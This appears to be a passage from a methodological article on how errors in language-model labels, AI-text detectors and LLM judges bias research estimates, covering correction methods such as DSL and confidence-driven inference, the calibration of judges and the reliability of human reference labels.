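| | English only | Bilingual | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True share | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Raw share | 18.0% | 37.2% | 27.6% |
| Corrected with average rates | 2.7% | 37.3% | 20% |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The correction gives the exact overall share but large errors for both groups. It makes bilingual sites appear to use AI fourteen times as much as English ones, when both use it equally. Even the overall figure is right only for this mix of pages. If bilingual pages grew from half to four-fifths of the total, the same correction would report an overall share of 30%, although the true share was still 20%.

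Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated separate false-alarm rates by language, type of website, text length and how central a site is in the web's network of links. They also used a second kind of detector on the English pages. They left Pangram 4 out of the main estimate because it tended to miss the same machine-written texts as a related open detector, so counting both would have exaggerated the evidence. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026.

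Researchers can correct estimates separately only for groups where they know the detector's error rates. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that appeared in none of the labelled test sets, so the researchers used a single sensitivity of about 36% for all languages other than English. If the detector catches 54% of machine-written pages in one of those languages, and false alarms are rare, the estimate for that language will be about one and a half times the true value.

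A school can correct its estimate of how many students cheat, but this doesn't help a student who has been accused, because the school still has to decide what to do about each flagged essay. Suppose 10% of students in each of two groups submit machine-written essays, and a detector catches 80% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest essays in one group and 10% in the other, a flagged essay is machine-written 90% of the time in the first group but only 47% of the time in the second. The school could use a stricter cut-off for the second group, but it would have to know who is in that group, and it would catch fewer of the cheaters in it.

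### When filtered text trains the next filter

A filter's errors could reinforce themselves. Suppose a language model gives low ratings to web pages written in dialect, and a filter copies those ratings and removes most of the dialect. Developers then train a new model on the filtered pages, which contain less dialect than the previous model's training data. If the new model rates dialect even lower as a result, the next filter will remove more of it.

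Developers usually apply each new filter to a fresh crawl of the web, so the loss of dialect text doesn't automatically compound. Suppose dialect makes up 1% of the web and each filter keeps dialect pages half as often as other pages. Each fresh crawl would then be about 0.5% dialect after filtering. Filtering the same collection three times in a row would instead reduce the share to roughly 0.5%, 0.25% and then 0.125%. With fresh crawls, the share keeps falling only if each new model scores dialect lower than the one before, or if the web changes.

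Some quality filters already select pages partly for their resemblance to what earlier models wrote, because their trusted text includes synthetic text. OpenOrca, one of the trusted collections in Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, consists largely of text written by GPT models. The filter used to build the widely used DCLM dataset had OpenHermes, another synthetic collection, in its trusted text. As the share of machine-written pages grows, such filters have more of this text to select.

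Nait Saada and colleagues tested one round of part of this loop. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web collection, then used that selection as the trusted text for training a second filter. A model trained on the top 1% from the second filter scored 53.8% on their benchmark, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the first selection. But the second selection was also much stricter, and stricter filtering with OpenOrca had already raised scores without a second round, so the gain may not come from repeating the process. The researchers did not track which dialects or subjects each round removed, or use a newly trained model to rate pages for the next filter. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether bias against a group of writers grows from one generation to the next.

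To measure how filtering training data affects a model's ratings of dialect, researchers could train one model on filtered pages and another on unfiltered pages, then have both rate the same explanations in a dialect and in standard English. If the model trained on filtered pages penalized the dialect more, they could build a filter from each model's ratings and compare how much dialect text each filter kept.

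Removing machine-written pages before training would reduce how much models learn from other models' output, but it could introduce a new bias against bilingual pages. At the cut-off Visokay and colleagues used, the open Pangram detector would discard 28.5% of human-written bilingual pages but only 4.5% of human-written English-only pages.

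## Research conclusions that rest on model-made labels

Researchers who have a model label thousands of speeches usually put the labels into a regression, a calculation of how one variable changes with another. They might use it to find out whether one party gives more populist speeches than its rival. If the model makes more errors on one party's speeches, those errors affect the estimated difference between the parties.

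Suppose 30% of the speeches by each of two parties, A and B, are populist. A model catches 90% of the populist speeches from either party. It wrongly flags 5% of A's other speeches and 15% of B's, perhaps because B's members use blunter language. It then labels 30.5% of A's speeches as populist and 37.5% of B's, although the parties are equally populist. If the sample has the same number of speeches from each party, 90% of the labels are correct overall.

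A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups were the same, and researchers usually call a result *significant* if its p-value is below 0.05. With 100 speeches per party, a gap of 7 points has a p-value of about 0.3, so most researchers would attribute it to chance. With 1,000 per party, the same gap has a p-value of about 0.001, so researchers would mistake a gap caused by labelling error for a real difference between the parties.

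The same error rates can also hide or reverse a real difference:

| True share, A | True share, B | Measured share, A | Measured share, B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 30.5% | 37.5% | False difference |
| 30% | 20.7% | 30.5% | 30.5% | Real difference hidden |
| 30% | 25% | 30.5% | 33.8% | Real difference reversed |

In a linear regression of the labels on a variable x, such as party, the estimated slope is on average

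β + Cov(e, x) / Var(x),

where β is the true slope and e is the label minus the truth. In the first row, e averages 0.5 points for A and 7.5 for B, which gives the false gap of 7. Overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) likewise warns that labels can bias a regression even when more than 90% of them are correct.

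Labeling errors do less damage when they are unrelated to the study's other variables. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random error mainly makes associations look weaker. But many errors are not random in this sense. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted a model's annotations by 12 to 13 points. In a study comparing famous companies with obscure ones, a shift like that could easily be mistaken for a real difference between the two groups.

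### Thirty-seven tasks, labelled again

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets. The tasks included detecting humor, hate speech and political ideology. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

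The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses. Each one divided a dataset into two groups and asked whether a label was more common in one of them, for instance whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each regression with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, about 1.4 million regressions in all. Treating the human result as the truth, they counted four kinds of error:

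- *Type I*, a false positive: the model's labels give a significant difference and the human labels don't.
- *Type II*, a false negative: the human labels give a significant difference and the model's labels don't.
- *Type S*, a sign error: both differences are significant, but in opposite directions.
- *Type M*, a magnitude error: both are significant and in the same direction, but they differ in size.

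The overall risk is (Type I + Type II + Type S)/2, where the Type I rate is a share of the hypotheses without a real difference and the other two are shares of those with one. It is therefore the error rate a researcher would have if half of all tested hypotheses were true. These are some of the results:

| Source of labels | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Average error in size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
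| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

Conclusions from the smallest models' labels were thus hardly better than conclusions from random labels. Even GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When there is no real difference, a test at the 0.05 level should give a significant result about 5% of the time.

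The risk ranged from 5% for humor to more than 65% for some tasks on ideology and factuality. More accurate labels lowered the risk on average, but on one task, some labels that scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Baumann and colleagues also asked what a dishonest researcher could do by trying every model and prompt and reporting only the most convenient result. Such a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, hidden 98.1% of the real differences, and reversed 68.3% of them. These rates are high partly because 18 models with five prompts each give 90 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive 99% of the time. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 69.7%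 of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. This is a good reason to choose the model and prompt before looking at the results, or to report every combination tried.

### Why results near the threshold flip

Suppose human labels give a difference of 4.1 points with a standard error of 2, for a p-value of 0.04. If a model's labels shrink the difference by a tenth, to 3.7 points, the p-value rises to 0.065. The estimates are nearly the same, but only the first is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. A difference of 12 points would easily remain significant after the same shrinkage. In the replication, error rates approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05.

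The team used another regression to see which factors predicted a wrong conclusion. Whether a significant difference had been found accounted for 56.6% of the explained variation, the task for 20.8%, the distance from the threshold for 10.2% and the accuracy of the labels for 7.7%. The style of the prompt accounted for about 0.1%.

Prompts may matter more than this result suggests. The regression recorded only whether a prompt included examples and whether it was brief or detailed. It also included label accuracy as a separate factor, so any benefit a prompt had through improving accuracy was counted under accuracy. Accuracy differed by more than 10 points on average between the best and worst prompts for a task. All the factors together explained only 15.4% of the variation in whether conclusions were wrong, so distance from the threshold accounts for less than 2% of the total. A p-value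 near 0.05 is a useful warning, but conclusions can also be wrong when the p-value is far from 0.05.

Dallas Card's essay *Language Model Hacking* objects that this fragility comes from using a fixed threshold and has little to do with language models. The objection holds for borderline cases, and a check by Baumann and colleagues shows roughly how many there are. When human and model labels led to different conclusions, the two estimated effects differed significantly only 58% to 66% of the time. In the other cases, more than a third of the total, the model's estimate was statistically compatible with the human one. Card's objection is less convincing where the estimates did differ significantly.

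### How far to trust the 31%

The most obvious weakness is that the study treats human labels as the truth. Suppose the true shares in two groups of 1,000 texts are 30% and 36%, and the human labellers have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85. Their labels would show a gap of 4.2 points, with a p-value of 0.053. A perfect model's labels would show the full 6 points, with a p-value of 0.004, and the study would count that correct result as a false positive.

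Baumann and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing texts on which the annotators disagreed. This probably improves the remaining labels but also makes the tasks easier than real ones, so it could bias the estimated risk in either direction. Card doubts the perfect agreement scores reported for most of the datasets, but the filtering explains them. The filtering also weakens the finding that human agreement doesn't predict how risky a task is, because it leaves little variation in agreement to study.

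A simulation of which effects would hold up in the wider population accounted for chance in the human results. In it, GPT-4o's false positives rose by almost 12 points, its missed and reversed effects became less common, and the average risk stayed about the same. The simulation corrects for having too few texts, but not for errors in the human labels.

Card's other main objection is that many of the hypotheses are artificial. Only 48.1% used information from the original dataset, such as an author's party or gender. The others split the texts by length, at random, or by whether they contained a certain word. Splitting by words could inflate the errors. If the question is whether posts containing "economy" are more often about economic policy, a model that relies on that word more than people do will make errors correlated with the explanatory variable. Calculating the risk separately for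 the hypotheses that used the original information would show how much this matters.

He also suggests making more use of the random splits, where any significant difference must be false. That test would be less informative than it sounds, because a model's errors can't depend on which half of a random split a text belongs to. Even very bad labels would produce false positives only about 5% of the time. The dangerous errors are those related to a real difference between groups, which a random split doesn't have.

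### Correcting the regression

If people label some of the texts, a researcher can correct the regression in much the same way as prediction-powered inference corrects a single proportion. *Design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample for people to label, and record the probability π with which each text could be chosen.
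2. Use the sample to learn a prediction g of the human label from the model's label and the other variables, such as party. Each text's prediction comes from a version fitted without that text.
3. Give every text the value Ỹ = g + (S/π)(Y − g), where Y is the human label and S is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise.
4. Run the regression on Ỹ.

Say π is 0.1, and the prediction for a speech that isn't populist is 0.8. If nobody labels the speech, its value is 0.8. If someone does, its value is 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. Over many random samples the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−7.2) = 0, which is the human label. This holds for every speech however bad the prediction is, so errors that favor one party no longer bias the result. Values like −7.2 do make the result noisier, but less so when the predictions are good.

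In the two-party example, 89% of A's flagged speeches really are populist, but only 72% of B's are. Because step 2 includes party, g can learn this difference, which leaves less for step 3 to correct.

*Confidence-driven inference* (CDI), from Kristina Gligorić and colleagues, is more selective about which texts people label. The model outputs a confidence rating with each label, and a second program uses these ratings and the human labels collected so far to predict where the model is likely to be wrong. CDI is more likely to select those texts for human labelling. To keep the estimate unbiased, it weights each human-labelled text by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a text with a 50% chance counts twice and one with a 5% chance counts twenty times. Like PPI++, CDI also adjusts how much weight to give the model's labels.

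Baumann and colleagues tested both corrections. When they replaced some of the model's labels with human ones and applied no correction, the false-positive rate remained between 30% and 38%. CDI reduced it to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it considerably. But the corrections raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

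The simplest alternative was to run the regression on the human labels alone. With 100 labels, this gave about 10% false positives. The paper concludes that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels (though no task had more than 10,000 texts). This is true but easy to misread, because a very small study also rarely detects real effects. If the true shares are 30% and 40%, a study with 50 human labels per group will detect the difference only 18% of the time, compared with more than 90% of the time with 500 per group. In the replication, 1,000 human labels reduced the overall risk to about 20%, lower than any method that used a model.

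That comparison somewhat favors human labels, because the reference result came from the full set of them. A sample of 1,000 was at least a tenth of every dataset, and more than half of a few, so it included a sizable share of the data behind the "true" conclusion. A model is most useful when people can label only a tiny fraction of the texts. Since each task had no more than 10,000 texts, the experiment could test this situation only with the smallest samples of human labels.

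Card was still surprised that DSL did worse than the human labels alone, since in theory it should tend to do better. He suspects that a few bad cases distort the average. Another likely reason is that step 2 has to learn its predictions from the same small sample. Card also cites a separate replication by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues, which found that most studies needed about 800 to 1,000 human labels before DSL helped.

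### Results with 2026 models

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the other models in the replication are from 2025 or earlier. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Qwen3-32B on three datasets. Their study is much smaller than the 37-task replication and measures the typical error in the regression slopes instead of counting wrong conclusions. These are the errors in percentage points for two of the datasets, with 300 human labels for the hateful comments and 450 for the protests:

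| Data and model | Model labels, uncorrected | DSL | Human labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful comments, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.86 | 4.86 | 5.23 |
| Hateful comments, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.51 | 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Hateful comments, Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Types of protest, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.98 | 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Types of protest, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.47 | 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Types of protest, Qwen3-32B | 3.41 | 4.40 | 5.19 |

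Here DSL beat the human labels alone every time, as it did on the third dataset. For the protests, the improvement with Claude is about what 50% more human labels would have achieved. However, the human-only estimate used the same value for every unlabelled text, which can be less precise than an ordinary regression on the labelled texts, depending on how the sample was drawn.

The uncorrected labels often gave the smallest error. With a few hundred human labels, the noise that a correction adds can exceed the bias it removes. But a researcher who has only the model's labels can't tell whether their case is like Qwen's or Claude's on the hateful comments. The 95% intervals for the corrected estimates contained the reference value 93% to 95% of the time.

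Qwen3-32B, which was also in the 37-task replication, had a lower uncorrected error than the two newer models on both datasets in the table. Three datasets are too few to show whether newer models lead to fewer wrong conclusions, but they give no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

Wang and Li also asked each model for the probability of every category instead of a single label, so a borderline comment might get 0.55 for hate speech and a clear case 0.99. Using these probabilities in DSL lowered the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6% to 4.1%. When human labels were few, this reduced the number needed by up to about 12%. Without DSL's correction, the probabilities helped in only five of the nine combinations.

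All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to projects where ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. The method applies the DSL formula twice, first to correct the annotators' labels with the expert's, and then to correct the model's labels with the result. In simulations where the annotators' labels were informative, this reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

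*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes a correction that uses three or more imperfect labels for each text and needs no trusted ones. Like the methods for unlabelled judges, it depends on assumptions about how the labellers' errors are related, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Separating kinds of annotation error

Some mistakes may come from an unclear task and others from a weak model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate the two for labels on an ordered scale. They call an error of one step a *boundary* error and an error of two or more steps a *conceptual* one. Two new annotators then label a small sample with the same instructions as the model. If people make errors of one type at rate h and the model at rate m, the share attributed to the task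 is

hm / (h + m),

and the rest of m is attributed to the model.

GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on four education tasks, such as rating how well a teacher builds on a student's remark. Nearly all of the improvement was in the part of the error attributed to the model, while the part attributed to the task changed by less than one point. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the method and suggest using the task's share of the error to estimate the most that better prompts could help.

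However, the formula itself produces much of this stability. Suppose people err on 20% of the items, and a new model lowers the error rate from 50% to 40%. The task's share barely changes, from 14.3% to 13.3%, while the model's share falls from 35.7% to 26.7%. The calculation uses only the two error rates, so it would give the same answer even if the people and the model had made mistakes on completely different items. Comparing their errors item by item would be a better test. The main results also rest on human samples of only 20 items per task.

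Small labeling errors can bias a regression more than large ones. Suppose a model rates 30% of one party's speeches one step too high on a five-point scale. That raises the party's average by 0.3 points. If the model instead misses by two steps on 10% of each party's speeches, half of them too high and half too low, the averages don't change. A researcher comparing parties should therefore check the errors separately for each party.

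### Statistics on how people use chatbots

AI companies use their own models to classify millions of private conversations, then publish statistics about them. They do this partly for privacy, since a program can sort messages without any employee reading them. In OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues reported that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. They also found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% in about a year.

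To validate the classifiers, the researchers compared their labels with those of human annotators on messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The classifiers agreed well with the annotators on whether a message was about work, but only a little better than chance on how satisfied the user seemed. The work statistics are therefore much more trustworthy than the satisfaction ones. But WildChat's users knew their conversations would be published, so error rates measured there may not apply to private chats.

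The trend is more robust than the levels. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 throughout. A measured fall in work messages from 47% to 30% would mean a true fall from 46% to 25%, so the classifier would have understated the change. The trend could be misleading if the error rates also changed, for example because new users phrased their work requests more casually. OpenAI could check this by asking people who agree to share their chats to label messages from the beginning and end of the period.

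Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues, used Claude to identify the values Claude expressed in about 300,000 conversations. Helpfulness and professionalism were among the most common. Human reviewers agreed with nearly all of the values Claude extracted in a sample. This is good evidence that Claude rarely invented values, but reviewers who start from Claude's list may not notice values it missed.

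Having a model classify its own conversations matters more here than in OpenAI's study, which mostly classified what users wanted. Claude's training shaped both how it answers and what it labels as helpful. If it learned to treat long, polite answers as helpful, it will write such answers and then count them as helpful, even when the user got nothing from them. Anthropic acknowledged that using Claude could bias the results toward Claude's own principles.

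Researchers could use the crossed designs that test judges for self-preference here too. Claude and other developers' models would all label the same answers, some written by Claude and some by its rivals. If Claude rated its own answers higher for helpfulness than the other models did, but did not do the same for its rivals' answers, the published figure would be partly a product of the classifier. Human labels on the same answers would help show which models' labels were more accurate. Outside researchers could run this test on public conversations.

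## What the human reference is worth, and how errors pass down a chain

Most corrections for a model's errors treat human labels as correct, so the value of a corrected result depends on what those labels are ultimately based on.

### What a reading leads back to

A shop can trace the mass of a bag of flour through its scale, a test weight and a laboratory's standards to the definition of the kilogram. Since 2019 that definition has rested on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature. Possolo and colleagues explain that laboratories can now realize the kilogram themselves with an instrument called a Kibble balance. Before the change, they depended on the metal kilogram in Paris, which its keepers used only once every 50 years.

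Suppose a chatbot scores 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness. The score comes from a judge model, whose reference is a few hundred answers rated by twenty crowdworkers with a page of instructions. The chain stops there, so if a second team hires nurses instead, or rewrites the instructions, it has a different reference, and there is no higher one to settle which of the two is more accurate.

In metrology, according to Possolo and colleagues, the value of a category can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community accepts, though not to the international system of units. Geologists, for instance, rank a mineral's hardness by which of ten reference minerals, from talc to diamond, it can scratch. Counts also need a reference. A technician who counts 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells relies on a standard for what a neutrophil looks like, and because neutrophils vary, that standard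 needs a varied set of pictures. Similarly, a count of helpful answers needs an annotation guide with enough examples to show how helpful answers vary.

*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 33406:2024 treats reference materials whose certified property is a category. If a laboratory assigns the category by measuring a quantity, such as a melting point, the usual rules of traceability apply to that quantity. If it assigns the category by comparison with reference data or with another material that already has a value, the accompanying documents should state that reference. A helpfulness rating is closer to the second case. A team following this rule would write that its score is traceable to the ratings of twenty crowdworkers, who were recruited in a stated way and used version 3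 of a guide, which is a modest claim that readers can check.

Bilson and colleagues also propose giving a probability for every class instead of a single label, for example 70% harmful and 30% harmless. The normalized entropy, −Σpₖ log_K pₖ, can summarize the uncertainty in one number, where K is the number of classes and pₖ the probability of class k. It is 0 when one class is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. For the 70/30 label it is 0.88, so even a clear majority can leave a lot of uncertainty. NIST, the US metrology institute, grades its confidence in the identity of a material, such as the species of a ginkgo sample, on four levels and certifies the identity only at the highest, which few human labels for helpfulness would reach.

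### Two links in a chain

In a chain of weighings, the reference's error passes on in full. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025) shows this for a balance with a constant offset. If the trusted 1 kg weight really weighs 1.02 kg, the kitchen scale that reads 2 kg too high shows 3.02 kg. The user then calculates an offset of 2.02 kg, so every corrected reading is 20 grams too low. The difference in weight between two bags is still right, because both readings contain the same error.

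With yes-or-no labels, the errors shrink real differences, and each link shrinks them further. Suppose human raters have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 against the truth, so Youden's J is 0.8. Measured against the raters' labels, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. If the judge's errors depend only on the raters' label, it passes

- 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the truly correct answers, and
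- 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% of the truly wrong ones.

Its J against the truth is therefore 0.84 − 0.36 = 0.48, which is 0.8 × 0.6. The J values also multiply along longer chains, so three links with a J of 0.8 each give an overall J of 0.51.

Suppose one chatbot is right 60% of the time and another 50%. The raters pass 58% and 50% of their answers, and the judge passes 64.8% and 60%. Dividing the judge's gap of 4.8 points by its J of 0.6 gives 8 points, which is the raters' gap. To recover the true gap of 10 points, the team would also need the raters' error rates, which it can estimate only with a better reference, such as an expert.

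The multiplication rule is only a rough guide, because a judge normally reads the answers and never sees the raters' labels. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the raters', then in some of their disagreements the judge is right and the raters are wrong. With half of the answers correct, the same calibration data would then imply a J of 0.75 against the truth, not 0.48. A team that has only the two sets of labels can't tell which figure applies.

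### When raters and judge have the same taste

Mistakes that the raters and the judge share are more dangerous. Two hypothetical chatbots each give a good answer half the time, but one writes long answers and the other writes short ones. Raters pass 95% of the good long answers and 45% of the bad long ones, but only 75% of the good short answers and 5% of the bad short ones. The judge has the same four pass rates and is otherwise independent of the raters.

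Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but the human raters and the judge both pass 70% of the first one's answers and 40% of the second's. Calibrating the judge against the raters, even with separate labels for each chatbot, would show that their pass rates match exactly. The judge would seem to need no correction, and the 30-point gap between the chatbots would seem real.

The shared preference also makes the judge look more accurate. Its J against the raters' labels is 0.46 across both chatbots' answers. If length influenced neither the judge nor the raters, and both passed 85% of all good answers and 25% of all bad ones, they would be just as accurate overall, but J would be 0.36. A team that chooses the judge that agrees most with its raters may therefore get the one that best reproduces their biases.

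More labels from similar raters would not expose the problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses automated laboratory work, recommends independent measurements with different instruments or physical principles. The team could pad some answers with irrelevant sentences and give them to new raters. Padding can't make an answer better, so a higher pass rate for the padded versions would show that the human reference is biased.

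### How much people disagree

Kohli's study of nine judges had unusually good human labels, with 100 people labelling each item. But on some items those people split almost evenly among the three possible labels, so a few votes decided which answer counted as right. Differences in how much people disagreed on each item accounted for only 7% of the judges' shortfall from independent voting on the main dataset, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items more finely. People also share mistakes, but less often than the judges do. On three datasets the human annotators were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes, while the judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5.

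Most projects have far fewer labels per item. If 70% of people would call a post offensive, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still call it inoffensive 22% of the time.

The result also depends on which people the researchers choose. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges notice cultural mistakes in stories, ideas and advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In one example, a story describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Raters from other countries would probably have missed this mistake.

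The project recruited 44 native speakers. For each of 1,050 texts, two of the speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked possible errors. An error entered the reference only if every person who checked it agreed. None of the judges found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked.

The judges' overall scores are harder to interpret. The two best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, come from the same families as the two models that helped mark errors, so the reference may contain more of the errors that these families tend to detect. People confirmed every error in the reference, but they checked only those that a person or a model had already marked.

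Gemini 3.1 Pro also sorted the errors into types. On a sample of 191, its agreement with people was κ = 0.56, and people's agreement with each other was 0.59. Two people with a κ of 0.59 disagree fairly often, so a model can match that level of agreement and still make many mistakes of its own. Researchers still often use figures this close to justify replacing annotators with a model.

### When more than one rating is defensible

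Some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness, but some questions have more than one reasonable answer. The rater may lack context, or the instructions may not fully define a word like "toxic". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters must pick one answer anyway.

Suppose 100 people rate two posts. For the first, 45 are sure it is toxic and 55 are sure it isn't. For the second, 30 are sure it is toxic, 40 are sure it isn't, and 30 find both answers reasonable. If everyone must pick one answer and those 30 split evenly, each post gets 45 votes for "toxic". But a moderator who wants to remove any post that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic should remove only the second, because 60 raters could call it toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices don't contain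 enough information to recover this difference unless the instructions tell raters what to choose when in doubt.

In one study, nine commercial models completed 11 rating tasks, with prompts asking for a single answer and also for every reasonable answer. The models differed widely in which single answer they gave when more than one was reasonable. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, a model that had rated a summary's fluency as poor would also have accepted the opposite answer between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

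This affects which judge a team selects. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices did up to 31% worse at practical tasks, such as deciding which texts to remove, than judges chosen by their agreement on all reasonable answers. In the earlier version, forced choices ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first for judging toxicity and Mistral Small, which matched people's filtering decisions best, seventh of eight. The datasets didn't record every answer that people found reasonable, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate this by assuming that people waver about as much as the models do. The 31% depends on that assumption, but the proof doesn't.

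Metrologists use the term *definitional uncertainty* for the doubt that comes from not fully defining what is being measured. A steel rod has no single exact length until someone states the temperature, however good the ruler is. Similarly, a more detailed definition can make an unclear question clearer, while hiring more raters only gives a more precise figure for how people resolve it. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option with instructions for when to use it, or letting raters tick every reasonable answer. For existing forced-choice data, collecting both forced-choice and tick-all ratings for 100 items worked almost as well in their tests.

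### Models in place of people

Because human labels are expensive, researchers sometimes use a strong model's judgments as the reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), for example, reports how often judges agree with GPT-4's preferences. A judge scores higher on that test when it agrees with GPT-4, even where GPT-4 is wrong.

Using a model this way isn't always circular. Laboratories do most of their weighing with working standards, which they have checked against better ones. A panel of strong "gold" judges can be a working standard if a team has checked it against people or known facts, on the same kind of text, and accounts for the panel's errors in later results. The method becomes circular when the only evidence for the panel is that other models agree with it, or when the panel tends to make the same mistakes as the judge or system it tests.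 In Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges got the same 51 of 1,000 items wrong. If those judges had been the gold panel, a new judge that made the same 51 mistakes would have been marked correct on all of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested models as judges on the HELM benchmark, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models.

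Researchers who evaluate search systems have found similar effects. *Judging the Judges: A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (2025) describes a 2024 competition entry, built with a language model, that scored consistently higher under fully automatic judging than under manual judging. In the same competition, according to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), model judgments did not match human ones well for the top systems, which are the most important ones to tell apart in a competition.

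Reference labels credited to people may come largely from a model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of a *rubber-stamp effect*, in which people trust a model's labels and approve them without much scrutiny. The model would then agree closely with the reference even if it was inaccurate. Raters who ask a chatbot for help without saying so would cause the same problem.

### References that need no opinion

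*JuryProbe* (2026) tests panels that check facts without looking anything up. The test uses claims with deliberate errors, so the right verdict is known in advance, and it measures how often the judges accept the same false claim. Acceptances that look risky then go to a check against evidence. Several other references don't depend on anyone's opinion of the text either, but each leaves something for people to judge:

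| Reference | What it establishes | What people still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the code | The program passes these tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| A proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement is the theorem people meant |
| Planted texts | The property is present in these texts | Whether natural examples are as easy to spot |
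| Web pages from before chatbots | People wrote nearly all of them | Whether people still write in similar ways |

These references are far more reliable than ratings, and a team should use them wherever they fit. However, they suit only some measurements. A proof checker can confirm that an answer to a mathematics question is valid, but not that a student would find it helpful.

Still, a team can use planted errors to test part of a vaguer measurand, such as helpfulness. It could put a wrong dosage in some otherwise good medical answers and see whether the raters and the judge lower their helpfulness ratings. If neither does, the ratings are missing something that nearly everyone would include in helpfulness. The judge may catch a smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones, though, since a model's own mistakes could be harder to see than an altered number.

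### Calibrations expire

When NIST calibrates an instrument, the results apply only to that instrument at the time of the test. NIST also includes expiration dates on the certificates for its reference materials. Calibrations of hosted language models need similar limits because, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* points out, models can improve or degrade over time, and providers don't always announce updates.

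Even an improvement in the judge can cause a false result. Suppose a team has measured its judge's sensitivity as 0.9 and its specificity as 0.7, and the provider's next update raises the specificity to 0.8. The chatbot is still right 60% of the time, but the raw score the judge gives it drops from 66% to 62%. Correcting that score with the old error rates gives 53%, so the team would wrongly conclude that its chatbot had become worse.

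To catch this, the team can keep a fixed set of labelled answers and rerun the judge on them with every batch. Of 200 stored wrong answers, the old version would have passed about 60 and the new one about 40, which is easy to notice. The stored answers should stay private, or a later version may have seen them in training.

Downloading a model and keeping its weights and settings fixed prevents silent updates, but the calibration can still go out of date. The systems under test change, and as Li found with software agents, a judge can treat a newer version differently. The human reference can also change, for example when a company hires new raters or a harmless word becomes an insult.

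### What to write down

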